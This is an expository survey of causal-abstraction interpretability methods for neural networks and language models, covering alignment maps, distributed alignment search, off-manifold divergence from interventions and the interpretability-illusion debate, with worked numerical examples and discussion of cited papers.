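They began with the task of judging whether two pairs match, this time with a three-layer network and vectors instead of single bits. A flexible map gave nearly perfect IIA for the two-step algorithm at every layer. With rotations, IIA fell substantially at the third layer, which might have suggested that the network no longer kept the results for the two pairs separate there. A flexible map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

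Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to decide whether

$$(x_1{=}x_2 \text{ and } x_3{=}x_4) \;\text{ or }\; (x_3{=}x_4 \text{ and } x_5{=}x_6)$$

One algorithm evaluates the two brackets and joins them with "or". Another checks whether $x_3 = x_4$ and whether at least one of the other pairs is equal, then joins the results with "and". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to implement each algorithm in its second layer. With linear maps, each network's IIA was almost perfect for its own algorithm but only about 0.75 or 0.65 for the other. With flexible maps, the difference almost disappeared, so IIA no longer showed which algorithm the network had learned.

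The results for language models are more striking. In indirect object identification, a model has to continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person giving is the one mentioned first or second. Sutter and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published versions from throughout training:

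- With random weights, models of all four sizes aligned perfectly with the algorithm.
- The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task. Flexible maps could still align them with the algorithm, though less well than their untrained versions.
- The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map gave nearly perfect IIA at every step, including before training.

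A model with random weights has learned nothing about who receives a mango, so its correct answers after a swap must come from the map. The map was trained on a million swaps, each labelled with the correct answer. Random weights still give different inputs different states, so the map could learn to extract the names and their order. It then only had to find a state that made one name more likely than the other, because only those two names counted as answers. An IIA of 100% here shows that the states distinguish the inputs and that some state produces each answer, both of which are true of almost any network.

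A swap that uses the same prompt as base and source would expose the problem. Whatever map is used, $\phi^{-1}$ undoes $\phi$ and returns the original state, so the untrained model gives its usual answer, which is often wrong.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and still count these networks as implementing the algorithm, in a minimal sense. With the right map, one can control the output in the way the algorithm describes, and the proof shows how. But they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. Someone who solved the matching task the way the recoded circuit does would get the right answers, but we might not want to explain that success by saying that they compared the two pairs. An unrestricted map can guarantee the control claim, but it doesn't support the natural-use claim.

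### Allowing only linear maps

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. Linear maps can't perform the construction in the proof, and in networks with known algorithms they can be used to distinguish a right hypothesis from a wrong one. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, IIA with linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training but was sometimes higher, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the task.

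This restriction makes sense only if networks encode concepts linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard list successful searches for linear structure in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and judgments of truth. Another reason to expect such structure is that later parts of a system can easily use information that a linear function can extract. But these studies assumed linearity from the start, so they show that linear maps are often good enough without ruling out other ways to encode a concept.

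The clearest counterexample comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained them to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. Suppose the first position has magnitude 10 and the second has magnitude 1. The state for "A, B" would then be $10u_A + u_B$, and the state for "A, A" would be $11u_A$. Both copies of A lie along $u_A$, so no choice of directions contains only the symbol in first position. A linear swap therefore cannot isolate that variable, even though the network stores it.

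It is less clear whether large language models do anything similar. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly, such as days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. But Geiger, Harding and Icard write that no one has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "linear". The seven days of the week, arranged on a circle, lie in a plane rather than along one direction, and a subspace swap can copy that plane. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore count the days as a linear feature with more than one dimension. An early result on Othello also looked non-linear until other researchers found a linear description of the board. More recent work, including several 2026 papers, studies curved arrangements of states, so the question remains open.

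Linear maps can mislead even if concepts are linear. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can combine two unrelated directions into a variable that the model doesn't have. The paper imagines adding a neuron to a language model that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. The absurd hypothesis under test is that a male subject takes a singular verb ("The man next to the counter is") and a female subject takes a plural one ("The woman next to the counter are").

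Let $g$ be the value of the extra neuron, −1 for the man and +1 for the woman. Let $s$ be the state's position along the direction that the model really uses for number, where the verb is plural if $s$ is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so the man's state is $(g, s) = (-1, -1)$ and the woman's is $(1, -1)$. Now choose the linear map

$$\phi(g, s) = (g,\; s - g)$$

It turns the man's state into (−1, 0) and the woman's into (1, −2). Copying the first coordinate from the woman's run into the man's gives (1, 0), and undoing the map gives $g = 1$ and $s = 1$, so the model now writes "are". Copying the woman's whole state would have left the verb as "is", because her $s$ is also −1. The learned swap therefore changes the verb even though copying everything at the site would not.

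A rotation is less powerful because swapping along a single direction can move $s$ by at most half the difference in $g$. In this example, the swap can move $s$ from −1 to at most 0, just short of producing a plural verb. A general linear map has no such limit because it can stretch the state as well as rotate it. *Parasite Features* proves that a linear map can make the connection whenever one direction separates the inputs, another steers the output, and the inputs form tight enough clusters. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

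The effect also occurs in real models with no added neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues rotated the whole state and then applied a general linear map to just two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than using a rotation. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, this was enough for the subject's gender to control the number of the verb. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

No one would believe that hypothesis, but another of their cases is more worrying. In "The sum of 27 and 64 is", the ones digits add up to 11, so a person would carry a one to the tens. The MIB benchmark treats this carry as a plausible variable inside a model. Replacing it with the value from "The sum of 18 and 11 is", where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts with rotations had failed on Llama-3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. An ordinary report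 might have stopped at that result.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues then moved states to points all over the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction changed the answer. The unedited states all lay in the region where the answer stayed the same. In the same test on ordinary subject-verb agreement, states from singular and plural prompts each lay in the region that produced the matching verb form.

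They also removed the plane from the state. Accuracy on addition was 98.8%, compared with 99.1% for the intact model and 99.12% on average when they removed random planes. So the model hardly needs this plane to add, though backup components might have made up for part of the loss. The model may still represent the carry somewhere else, perhaps non-linearly.

### Penalising complexity

One could allow any map but trust simple ones more, instead of allowing only linear maps. The Pythia results suggest that this is reasonable, since the map needed became simpler as the model learned the task. Before training, only the more complex maps aligned the largest model perfectly with the algorithm. By the end of training, maps with one or two layers did too.

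It is hard to set a rule for how much IIA an extra layer should have to add before we accept it. Researchers faced the same question about probes, since a powerful classifier can learn to compute a property that the network never computes. They tried plotting a probe's accuracy against its complexity, measuring how briefly one can describe the probe together with its errors, and testing probes on control tasks with arbitrary labels. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, none of these proposals settled the debate, and the same problem now affects alignment maps.

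Complexity can also mean several things. The map that joined gender to verb number is a simple two-by-two matrix, and the problem was how much it stretched the state. A limit on stretching would address this directly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses such a limit for a different purpose, comparing networks. Its linear maps may not lengthen any vector, either from states to the abstract description or back. For an invertible map between spaces of the same size, this leaves only rotations and reflections. But a rotation can still join unrelated directions if the clusters are far enough apart.

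### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The map in the theorem's proof is in effect an infinite lookup table, so it might fail on inputs outside its training data. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* gives some evidence for this. It tests a third algorithm for the matching task, which stores the first object and does everything else in one step. Even flexible maps stayed near 50% IIA for this algorithm, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues cut the training set from 1,280,000 swaps to 1,000, a map reached over 99% on those same swaps by memorising them, but it couldn't learn a general rule.

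The results depend heavily on what counts as a new input. The untrained Pythia models got perfect scores on sentences that had not been used to train the map, so an ordinary test set did not reveal a problem. But the names in those sentences had appeared in the training data. In a further experiment with the largest model, Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, and could no longer align the untrained model with the algorithm. For the trained model, the flexible map still worked perfectly and the linear map did fairly well.

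Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to the theorem mainly by appealing to generalisation. We rarely want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen. If a child can match pairs of shapes and faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to manage pairs of arrows too, once they can tell up from down. We would have no reason to expect this of a child who had memorised the right answer for each combination of shapes and faces. On their view, an algorithm explains a network's behaviour when it helps us predict what the network will do in new cases. It is unlikely to do so if its variables have little to do with how the network works.

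They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025) as evidence that this can work in practice. In one task, models judged whether a price lies between two numbers, and some variants used other currencies. Variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on such variants, including in cases where other prediction methods could fail.

The same demand applies to interventions. A researcher could train the map on swaps of one variable at a time and then test it on swaps of two variables from different sources. If the algorithm describes the network, it should predict the results of the two-variable swaps without further training of the map.

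However, a map can also generalise because it has learned a rule of its own. The swaps in *Parasite Features* worked on held-out prompts. If a direction separates men from women in general, a map that connects it to verb number should work for new nouns too. The recoded circuit matches the two-step algorithm on all 16 possible inputs and under every swap, so no input could reveal a mismatch. But holding $D_1$ constant, without any recoding, shows that the output doesn't depend on it.

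## Swaps that create states the model never reaches

Alignment maps restricted to rotations are much less able to use states that no input produces, but a swap may still create such a state, as the slanted swap did with (2.8, 4.4). The later layers turn that state into "she", but this may be poor evidence of how they handle an ordinary sentence.

### Mixing two natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show with a simple shape how copying part of a state causes this. Suppose a network's states for some class of inputs have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius $r$ around a centre $c$. Two of the states on its edge are $c + (r, 0)$ and $c + (0, r)$. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $c + (r, r)$, whose distance from the centre is

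$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2}$$

This is about 41% farther from the center than the edge is. Each coordinate's value occurs naturally, but the two never occur together, because a point in a disc can't have large values for both coordinates.

Copying coordinates from one natural state into another is guaranteed to produce a natural state only if the set of natural states contains every combination of the coordinates' natural values. Among convex shapes, which have no holes or dents, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. In a ball, an ellipse or a tilted box, copying coordinates between some pairs of natural states produces a state outside the shape.

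For a subspace swap, the relevant axes are the swapped directions and those perpendicular to them. In the original coordinates, the king state is (1, 2) and the queen state is (6, 2), so copying either coordinate from one to the other gives back one of the two states. But measured along (0.6, 0.8) and the perpendicular direction, the same states are (2.2, 0.4) and (5.2, −3.6). Copying the queen state's first component into the king state then gives (5.2, 0.4), which is a third state.

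The proof doesn't establish how many pairs go wrong, or by how much. Even a whole-state swap at one token can create an unnatural combination, because the states at the other tokens still come from the base run.

### Measuring the divergence

Grant and colleagues then measured three kinds of edit in language models. Only one, Boundless DAS, was a swap, and they measured it in a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. The other two, both in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, were adding a mean-difference vector and replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them.

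Their main score was the Earth Mover's Distance (EMD). If each set of states is a pile of earth, the EMD is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one pile into the other. Suppose two natural states lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and two edited states lie at 0 and 3. The average is smallest when the state at 0 stays in place and the state at 1 moves to 3, so the EMD is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.

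Any two samples of natural states also differ somewhat, so the score needs a baseline. Each edit is meant to imitate a natural state. The mean-difference edit, for example, is meant to imitate the state the model has when the input really contains the other item. Grant and colleagues used the EMD between these target states and the original natural states as the baseline, and all three methods exceeded it.

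This shows that the edited states differ from natural ones as a group, but not which of them are unnatural. If natural states lie equally often at 0 and 1, and an edit always produces 1, the EMD is 0.5 even though every edited state is natural. The samples were also small, with 1,000 natural states for Boundless DAS and 2,000 for the autoencoder. A state that looks unusual compared with these samples might be common on other kinds of text. Grant and colleagues present the result only as evidence that divergence is common, not as a reason to reject the three methods.

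### When divergence is harmless

An edit can move a state far from its usual range without affecting anything that follows. The simplest case involves the null space of a weight matrix $W$, the set of all vectors $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. Adding such a vector to a state changes nothing in the product:

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$$

In the king and queen example, the later layers compute $z = 1.8h_1 + 1.5h_2 - 8.8$. The vector (1.5, −1.8) is in the null space because 1.8 × 1.5 − 1.5 × 1.8 = 0. Adding it to the queen state gives (7.5, 0.2), a state that neither prompt produces, but $z$ is still +5.

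Most of a network is not a single matrix, so Grant and colleagues extend the idea to any function $\psi$, such as all the layers after the site. The behavioural null space for a set of states $X$ is

$$\mathcal{N}(\psi, X) = \{\, v : \psi(x+v) = \psi(x) \text{ for every } x \in X \,\}$$

Sometimes a change is harmless because the later layers use only part of what a coordinate contains. Suppose a coordinate $s$ determines whether a verb is plural, and only its sign matters. Common plural nouns have $s = 1$ and rare ones have $s = 3$. Copying $s$ from a rare plural noun to a common one creates a combination that never occurs, but the verb stays plural. This unnatural combination doesn't count against the claim that $s$ represents grammatical number.

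It may still count against other claims. In the null-space example, the first coordinate contributes 2.7 more to $z$ and the second contributes 2.7 less, so the total is unchanged, but anyone studying each coordinate's contribution would get the wrong numbers. A researcher may also deliberately push a state along a supposed null direction to check that nothing happens.

Grant and colleagues suggest projecting the edited state onto the region occupied by nearby natural states, then adding the difference between the edited state and its projection, $v$, to many other natural states. If the output hardly changes for any of them, they suggest treating the divergence as harmless. An edit may pass this test and still change the output substantially for states that weren't tried.

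### A decision that flips through a silent unit

Divergence is more serious when it activates a dormant pathway, which Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway. They illustrate this with a small network whose states have four coordinates. Three units read the state, and each replaces a negative result with zero:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) \\ u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5) \\ u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4) \end{aligned}$$

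The score is $u_1 + u_2 + u_3$, and a positive score means class A. Only four states occur naturally, two for each class. Averaging the class-A states gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and averaging the class-B states gives (0, 0, 1, 0.5). The mean-difference vector from B to A is therefore

$$\delta = (0.5,\; 0.5,\; 0,\; -0.5)$$

Adding $\delta$ to each class-B state should turn it into class A, and it does:

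| | State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, case 1, plus $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, case 2, plus $\delta$ | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

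In case 1, the whole score comes from $u_3$, which is inactive in all four natural states. The edit therefore produces the right answer through a unit that the network never uses to recognise class A. In case 2, $u_3$ stays inactive and the score comes from $u_1$, which has the same activation in the first class-A state.

Grant and colleagues write that the edit crosses the decision boundary "only by activating an off-manifold circuit". That is right for case 1 but not for case 2. Case 2 is still somewhat unusual, because the fourth coordinate supplies 0.25 of the input to $u_1$, which would be inactive without it. That coordinate is 0 in both natural class-A states, so a unit the model normally uses is responding to a combination of values it doesn't normally receive.

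They also propose moving the edited state to the nearest weighted average of natural class-A states and checking whether the decision survives. It doesn't, and they take this to confirm that divergence caused the flip. But both edited states move to the same point, the class-A average (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0. Even an edit that landed exactly on that average would fail the check, so the check can't separate case 1 from case 2.

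Swapping along $\delta$ is different from adding $\delta$, and here it gives different results. Both class-A states have the same component along $\delta$, so the swap gives the same result whichever of them is the source. In case 1, the swap produces (1/3, 1/3, 1, −1/3), which leaves all three units inactive, and the decision doesn't flip. In case 2, it produces (2/3, 2/3, 1, 1/3), which activates $u_1$ and $u_2$ but not $u_3$, for a score of 0.5.

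Swaps can cause similar trouble, though. In another example by Grant and colleagues, the sign of

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

determines the decision, and $h_1$ equals $h_2$ on every natural input. Those two coordinates always cancel, so the decision depends only on $h_3$ and $h_4$. Let the base be (1, 1, 1, 1), where $y = 1$, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1), where $y = -1$. Copying only $h_2$ gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and $y$ becomes −1, the same as in the source run. The swap seems to show that $h_2$ carries the decision, although its natural contribution always cancels. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models. Even so, every number in the edited state is one that occurs naturally, so a check of each coordinate's range would find nothing wrong.

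### Changes that appear only in other contexts

An edit that activates a hidden pathway may give the expected answer in one context and a different one elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call these effects dormant behavioural changes. To illustrate them, they extend the four-coordinate network so that it chooses among three classes:

$$y_A = u_1 + u_2 + 0.5u_3, \qquad y_B = 0.25, \qquad y_C = u_3 + v - 1$$

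Here $v$ is a number that depends on the context. The class with the highest score wins, and A wins any tie for first place.

In case 1, the edit makes $u_3 = 0.5$, so $y_A$ and $y_B$ are both 0.25 and $y_C$ is $v - 0.5$. The network answers A, as intended, when $v$ is at most 0.75, and C when $v$ is higher. On natural states $u_3$ is 0, so $y_C$ is $v - 1$, and the network doesn't answer C until $v$ exceeds 1.25. For values of $v$ between 0.75 and 1.25, the edit makes the network answer C, which no natural state would do. (Grant and colleagues end this range at 1, where the natural $y_C$ becomes positive, but $y_C$ must exceed 0.25 for the network to answer C.) The case 2 edit doesn't have this problem, because it leaves $u_3$ at 0.

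A researcher who tested the case 1 edit only in contexts where $v$ is below 0.75 would get the right answer every time. Similarly, a swap that always turns "he" into "she" after "said that" might make the model change language in a longer prompt. Nobody can test every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers test swaps in several contexts and report any divergence outside the null space.

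### Why should unnatural states matter?

Woodward's conditions don't require an intervention to produce a state that could have occurred on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Perhaps every physical process that could change the moon's pull, such as moving another massive body, would also disturb the tides directly. Woodward holds that the causal claim is still legitimate, because we can use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen if the moon's pull alone were different.

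With a neural network we don't need a theory, because we can set a state to any value and compute the result. If the state (2.8, 4.4) leads to "she", then setting the state to that value causes "she", whether or not any sentence produces that state.

Some philosophers think a mechanism should also be tested outside its normal range. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, argues that a complete account of a phenomenon also covers non-standard conditions. One of his examples is the voltage clamp, a device that holds the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane at a chosen level, which never happens in a normal organism. Two proposed mechanisms may predict the same nerve signals in a healthy animal but different behaviour under the clamp, so the experiment can rule one of them out. Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) note in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that much recent interventionist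 work also values causal generalisations that hold in a wide range of circumstances. By that standard, an account of how the model uses gender is rather limited if it works only for states the model normally reaches.

In *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, Weber (2017) argues that some interventions are more relevant than others. Biologists say that genes determine the sequence of amino acids in a protein. But the cell also uses molecules called tRNAs to match each piece of the genetic code to an amino acid, and an experimenter who swapped tRNAs at the right moments could also produce any sequence. Interventionism alone counts both genes and tRNAs as causes and gives no reason to single out genes.

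Weber answers that biologists mostly want to explain how living things function, so the relevant interventions are those that could also occur naturally and that the organism would survive. Many mutations in a gene meet both conditions. Altering the tRNAs would also change the cell's other proteins and kill the cell, and an alteration that affected only one protein would not occur naturally.

Weber doesn't deny that tRNAs are causes, but a real cause can still be irrelevant to a particular question. The same seems true of swaps. An unnatural state that produces "she" supports the control claim. But the natural-use claim is about how the model ordinarily operates, so if the new pronoun depends on a unit that no ordinary input activates, the swap doesn't support that claim, however reliable it is. Grant and colleagues likewise hold that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim the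 swap is meant to support.

This doesn't make Craver's advice wrong. The voltage clamp taught physiologists about ordinary nerve signals because the same parts of the cell operate with and without the clamp. Hodgkin and Huxley fitted equations to measurements made under the clamp, and those equations also predicted the time course of ordinary signals. They still declined to call their model an explanation, because other equations would have fitted just as well. Later researchers identified the channels in the membrane by several independent methods. Craver also says that the parts in an explanation should not exist only under contrived laboratory conditions, unless those conditions are what one wants to explain.

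A swap that creates a state the model never reaches can therefore be evidence that the model naturally uses the concept, but only if the units that respond to that state also produce the model's output on unedited inputs. In the four-coordinate network, $u_1$ meets this condition but $u_3$ does not.

Whether a model ever reaches a state also depends on which inputs count as ordinary. A unit that is inactive on every king and queen sentence might be active when the model reads a recipe. Weber deals with a similar difficulty in biology. Immature red blood cells make only haemoglobin, so their protein sequences don't vary, but genes play the same role in them as in other cells. Weber therefore counts the variation that normal processes could produce, even if it doesn't occur in the cells under study. For a language model, the natural distribution should likewise cover every state that ordinary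 text could produce. A pathway that is inactive on the test prompts is then only a candidate for a hidden one.

### Training swaps to stay close to natural states

If unnatural states are a risk, researchers can penalise a learned swap for producing them. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, which was first used for a different problem. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) compares networks by swapping parts of their states between them. With a brain, researchers may have recordings but no way to insert a state, so they have no output after the swap to train on. Grant instead searches the recordings for a state that already has the values the swapped state should have, and trains the swap to produce a state similar to it.

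Grant tested this on small recurrent networks trained to count objects, treating one of them as if nobody could edit it. Training with the CL loss gave higher accuracy for swaps into that network than the other methods compared.

Grant and colleagues apply the same idea to DAS. For each swap, they take natural states that have the variable values expected after the swap, and average them to get a target $h_{CL}$. If $\hat{h}$ is the edited state, the loss is

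$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{h} - h_{CL}\|^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat{h}\cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat{h}\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}$$

The first term penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. The researcher multiplies this loss by a weight $\epsilon$ and adds it to the usual DAS loss.

For the king base and the queen source, the target is the queen state (6, 2), because the prompts differ only in gender. Swapping along (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.8, 4.4). The squared distance to the target is 3.2² + 2.4² = 16, the cosine is 0.78, and the loss is 8 − 0.39 = 7.61. Swapping along (1, 0) gives the queen state itself and a loss of −0.5, the lowest possible value. The CL loss is therefore much lower for the direction that changes only the coordinate in which the two natural states differ.

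In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the EMD without lowering IIA. The original dataset contained few natural states with exactly the values needed for a swap, so Grant and colleagues had to generate a suitable input for each one. Generating these inputs requires a hypothesis precise enough to specify what the edited state should contain.

They also tested a version of the loss that compares only the swapped subspaces and needs no DAS loss. For this they built artificial states with two meaningful coordinates and 16 coordinates of noise, and trained a small network to sort them into ten classes:

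| Training objective for the swap | EMD along the two meaningful coordinates | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| DAS loss only | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Modified CL loss only | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

IIA was nearly perfect in both cases, so it barely reflected a more than fourfold difference in divergence. The difference mattered when Grant and colleagues learned the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. In that test, the CL loss led to higher IIA. Across 30 trained maps, each 0.1 increase in EMD in training was associated with a drop of about 3.4 percentage points in IIA on the other group, and EMD accounted for 73% of the variation in that IIA. But the maps came from three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of this relationship.

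A smaller divergence still doesn't guarantee the right mechanism, as Grant and colleagues acknowledge. One problem is that the CL loss targets an average of natural states, which may not behave like any of them. In the four-coordinate network, an edit that exactly reached the class-A average would have the lowest possible CL loss, but the network would not assign the resulting state to class A. Adding the DAS loss guards against this failure because it penalises wrong answers.

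The combination does not address right answers that arise in the wrong way. The two edited states in that network, (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), are equally far from the class-A average, and both are 0.87 from the nearest natural state. They also have the same CL loss, about −0.34. But one flips the decision through the silent unit, and the other flips it through a unit that class A normally uses. If anything, the DAS loss would favour the silent unit, because using that unit gives the higher score.

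Distance from natural states can even be misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. In their pronoun task, the swaps and other edits that succeeded through those pathways tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine successes did.

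## Swaps that succeed by a route the model does not use

An edited state's distance from natural states doesn't show how the swap worked, so a researcher has to examine the route from the edited site to the output. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a network small enough to do this by hand.

### Three hidden units

The network takes a number $x$ and returns the same number. It writes $x$ to three hidden units along (1, 0, 1) and reads the output from them along (0, 2, 1):

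$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Unit 1 changes with the input, but its output weight is 0, so it does not affect the output. Unit 2 has a large output weight, but it stays at 0 for every input. Only unit 3 both changes with the input and affects the output.

Let the base be $x = 1$ and the source $x = 5$. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), which differ by (4, 0, 4). Now swap along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The difference has a component of $4/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base state:

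$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1), \qquad y = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

This is exactly the source's output, although unit 3 still has its base value. The same happens with any pair of numbers, because half of their difference ends up in unit 2, whose weight of 2 makes up for the halving.

| What the swap copies | Edited state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
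| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The component along $v$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

A swap along a direction works only if the two runs differ along it and changing it affects the output. The direction $v$ meets the first condition through unit 1 and the second through unit 2. Makelov and colleagues call unit 1 causally disconnected and unit 2 dormant, and prove that an equal mix of two such directions has the strongest effect. Sutter and colleagues treat this as a special case of their parasite features, which can join any two causally unrelated directions.

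Copying units 1 and 2 in full has no effect, because unit 2 is 0 in the source run too. A swap inside a component can therefore have an effect that copying the whole component does not.

### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using a task called indirect object identification. In one example, the prompt names Kristi and Juana and stops just before saying whom Kristi gave a mango to. The model has to supply "Juana", the name mentioned only once. Wang and colleagues (2023) had already worked out much of the mechanism. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

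That MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons. Its output matrix converts their values into the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream, so the matrix must map at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. Any of these directions could serve as unit 1.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction for the order of the names in the MLP's hidden layer, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested both on names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training data. Their main score was the percentage by which a swap reduces the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and a negative score means that the swap increased the difference in favor of the right name.

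| What the swap copies | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that the output matrix maps to zero | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

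Swapping along one direction in the MLP moved the model almost halfway to the wrong name, while copying the whole hidden layer moved it slightly away from that name. Most of the first swap's effect depended on the part of the direction that the output matrix maps to zero. That part has no effect on the output by itself, but it differs between the two runs, as unit 1 does.

The effect didn't depend on anything the MLP had learned. When Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output, the logit difference fell even further. The problem also persisted with more dimensions. Swapping a learned 100-dimensional subspace reduced the logit difference by 62%, but the reduction was only 17% when they split each direction into the part that affects the output and the part that doesn't, and swapped the two parts separately.

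They therefore expect such directions to be common. If one component sends a signal to another through the residual stream, every MLP in between receives the signal as input, so some direction in its hidden layer will differ between the runs. Another direction will write to the residual stream in a way that affects the receiving component. A learned swap can combine the two directions, even if the MLP normally does nothing with the signal.

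The same problem appeared in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, swaps along learned directions in MLP layers could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but copying the whole hidden layer had a negligible effect. Makelov and colleagues also connected these swaps to ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to an MLP's output matrix. In layers 20 to 35, a closely related edit to the hidden state had nearly the same effect as ROME, and this hidden-state edit stopped working without the part that the matrix maps to zero. This may explain why other researchers found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. The problem doesn't matter if the goal is only to change the model's answer, but a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

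### An illusion or a distributed feature?

Makelov and colleagues called the effect an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that name in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. DAS is designed to find features spread over many neurons, and a network's activations will naturally vary along some directions that the next layer ignores. A direction that represents a feature faithfully may therefore include a part that has no effect of its own, so finding such a part is no reason to dismiss the direction.

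Wu and colleagues support this with the three-unit network. Unit 3 is the direction (0, 0, 1), which everyone accepts as genuine. Because the network's output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), we can split unit 3's direction into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't. When they used only the first part in the swap formula, the output rose from 1 to 1.8, compared with 5 for the full direction. That is only 20% of the full effect, so unit 3 would count as an illusion under the test that Makelov and colleagues used.

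This calculation uses a vector shorter than 1, but a subspace swap requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the vector to length 1 removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The component of (4, 0, 4) along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ is $4/\sqrt{5}$, and moving the state by 1 in that direction raises the output by $\sqrt{5}$. The output therefore rises by 4, to 5.

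However, the slanted direction $v$ also passes the rescaled test. Only one direction affects this network's output, so removing the ineffective part of $v$ and rescaling the rest also gives $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't separate the two directions here, but the reason differs from theirs. In GPT-2, the MLP's output matrix responds to many directions, so two directions can still differ after their ineffective parts are removed.

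Holding a direction constant also doesn't show whether the network uses it. If we fix either the hidden state's component along $v$ or unit 3, the output no longer depends on $x$. But if we fix units 1 and 2 together, the network still returns the right number. Whether we should conclude that the network uses $v$ depends on whether units 1 and 2 really are a separate part of the network.

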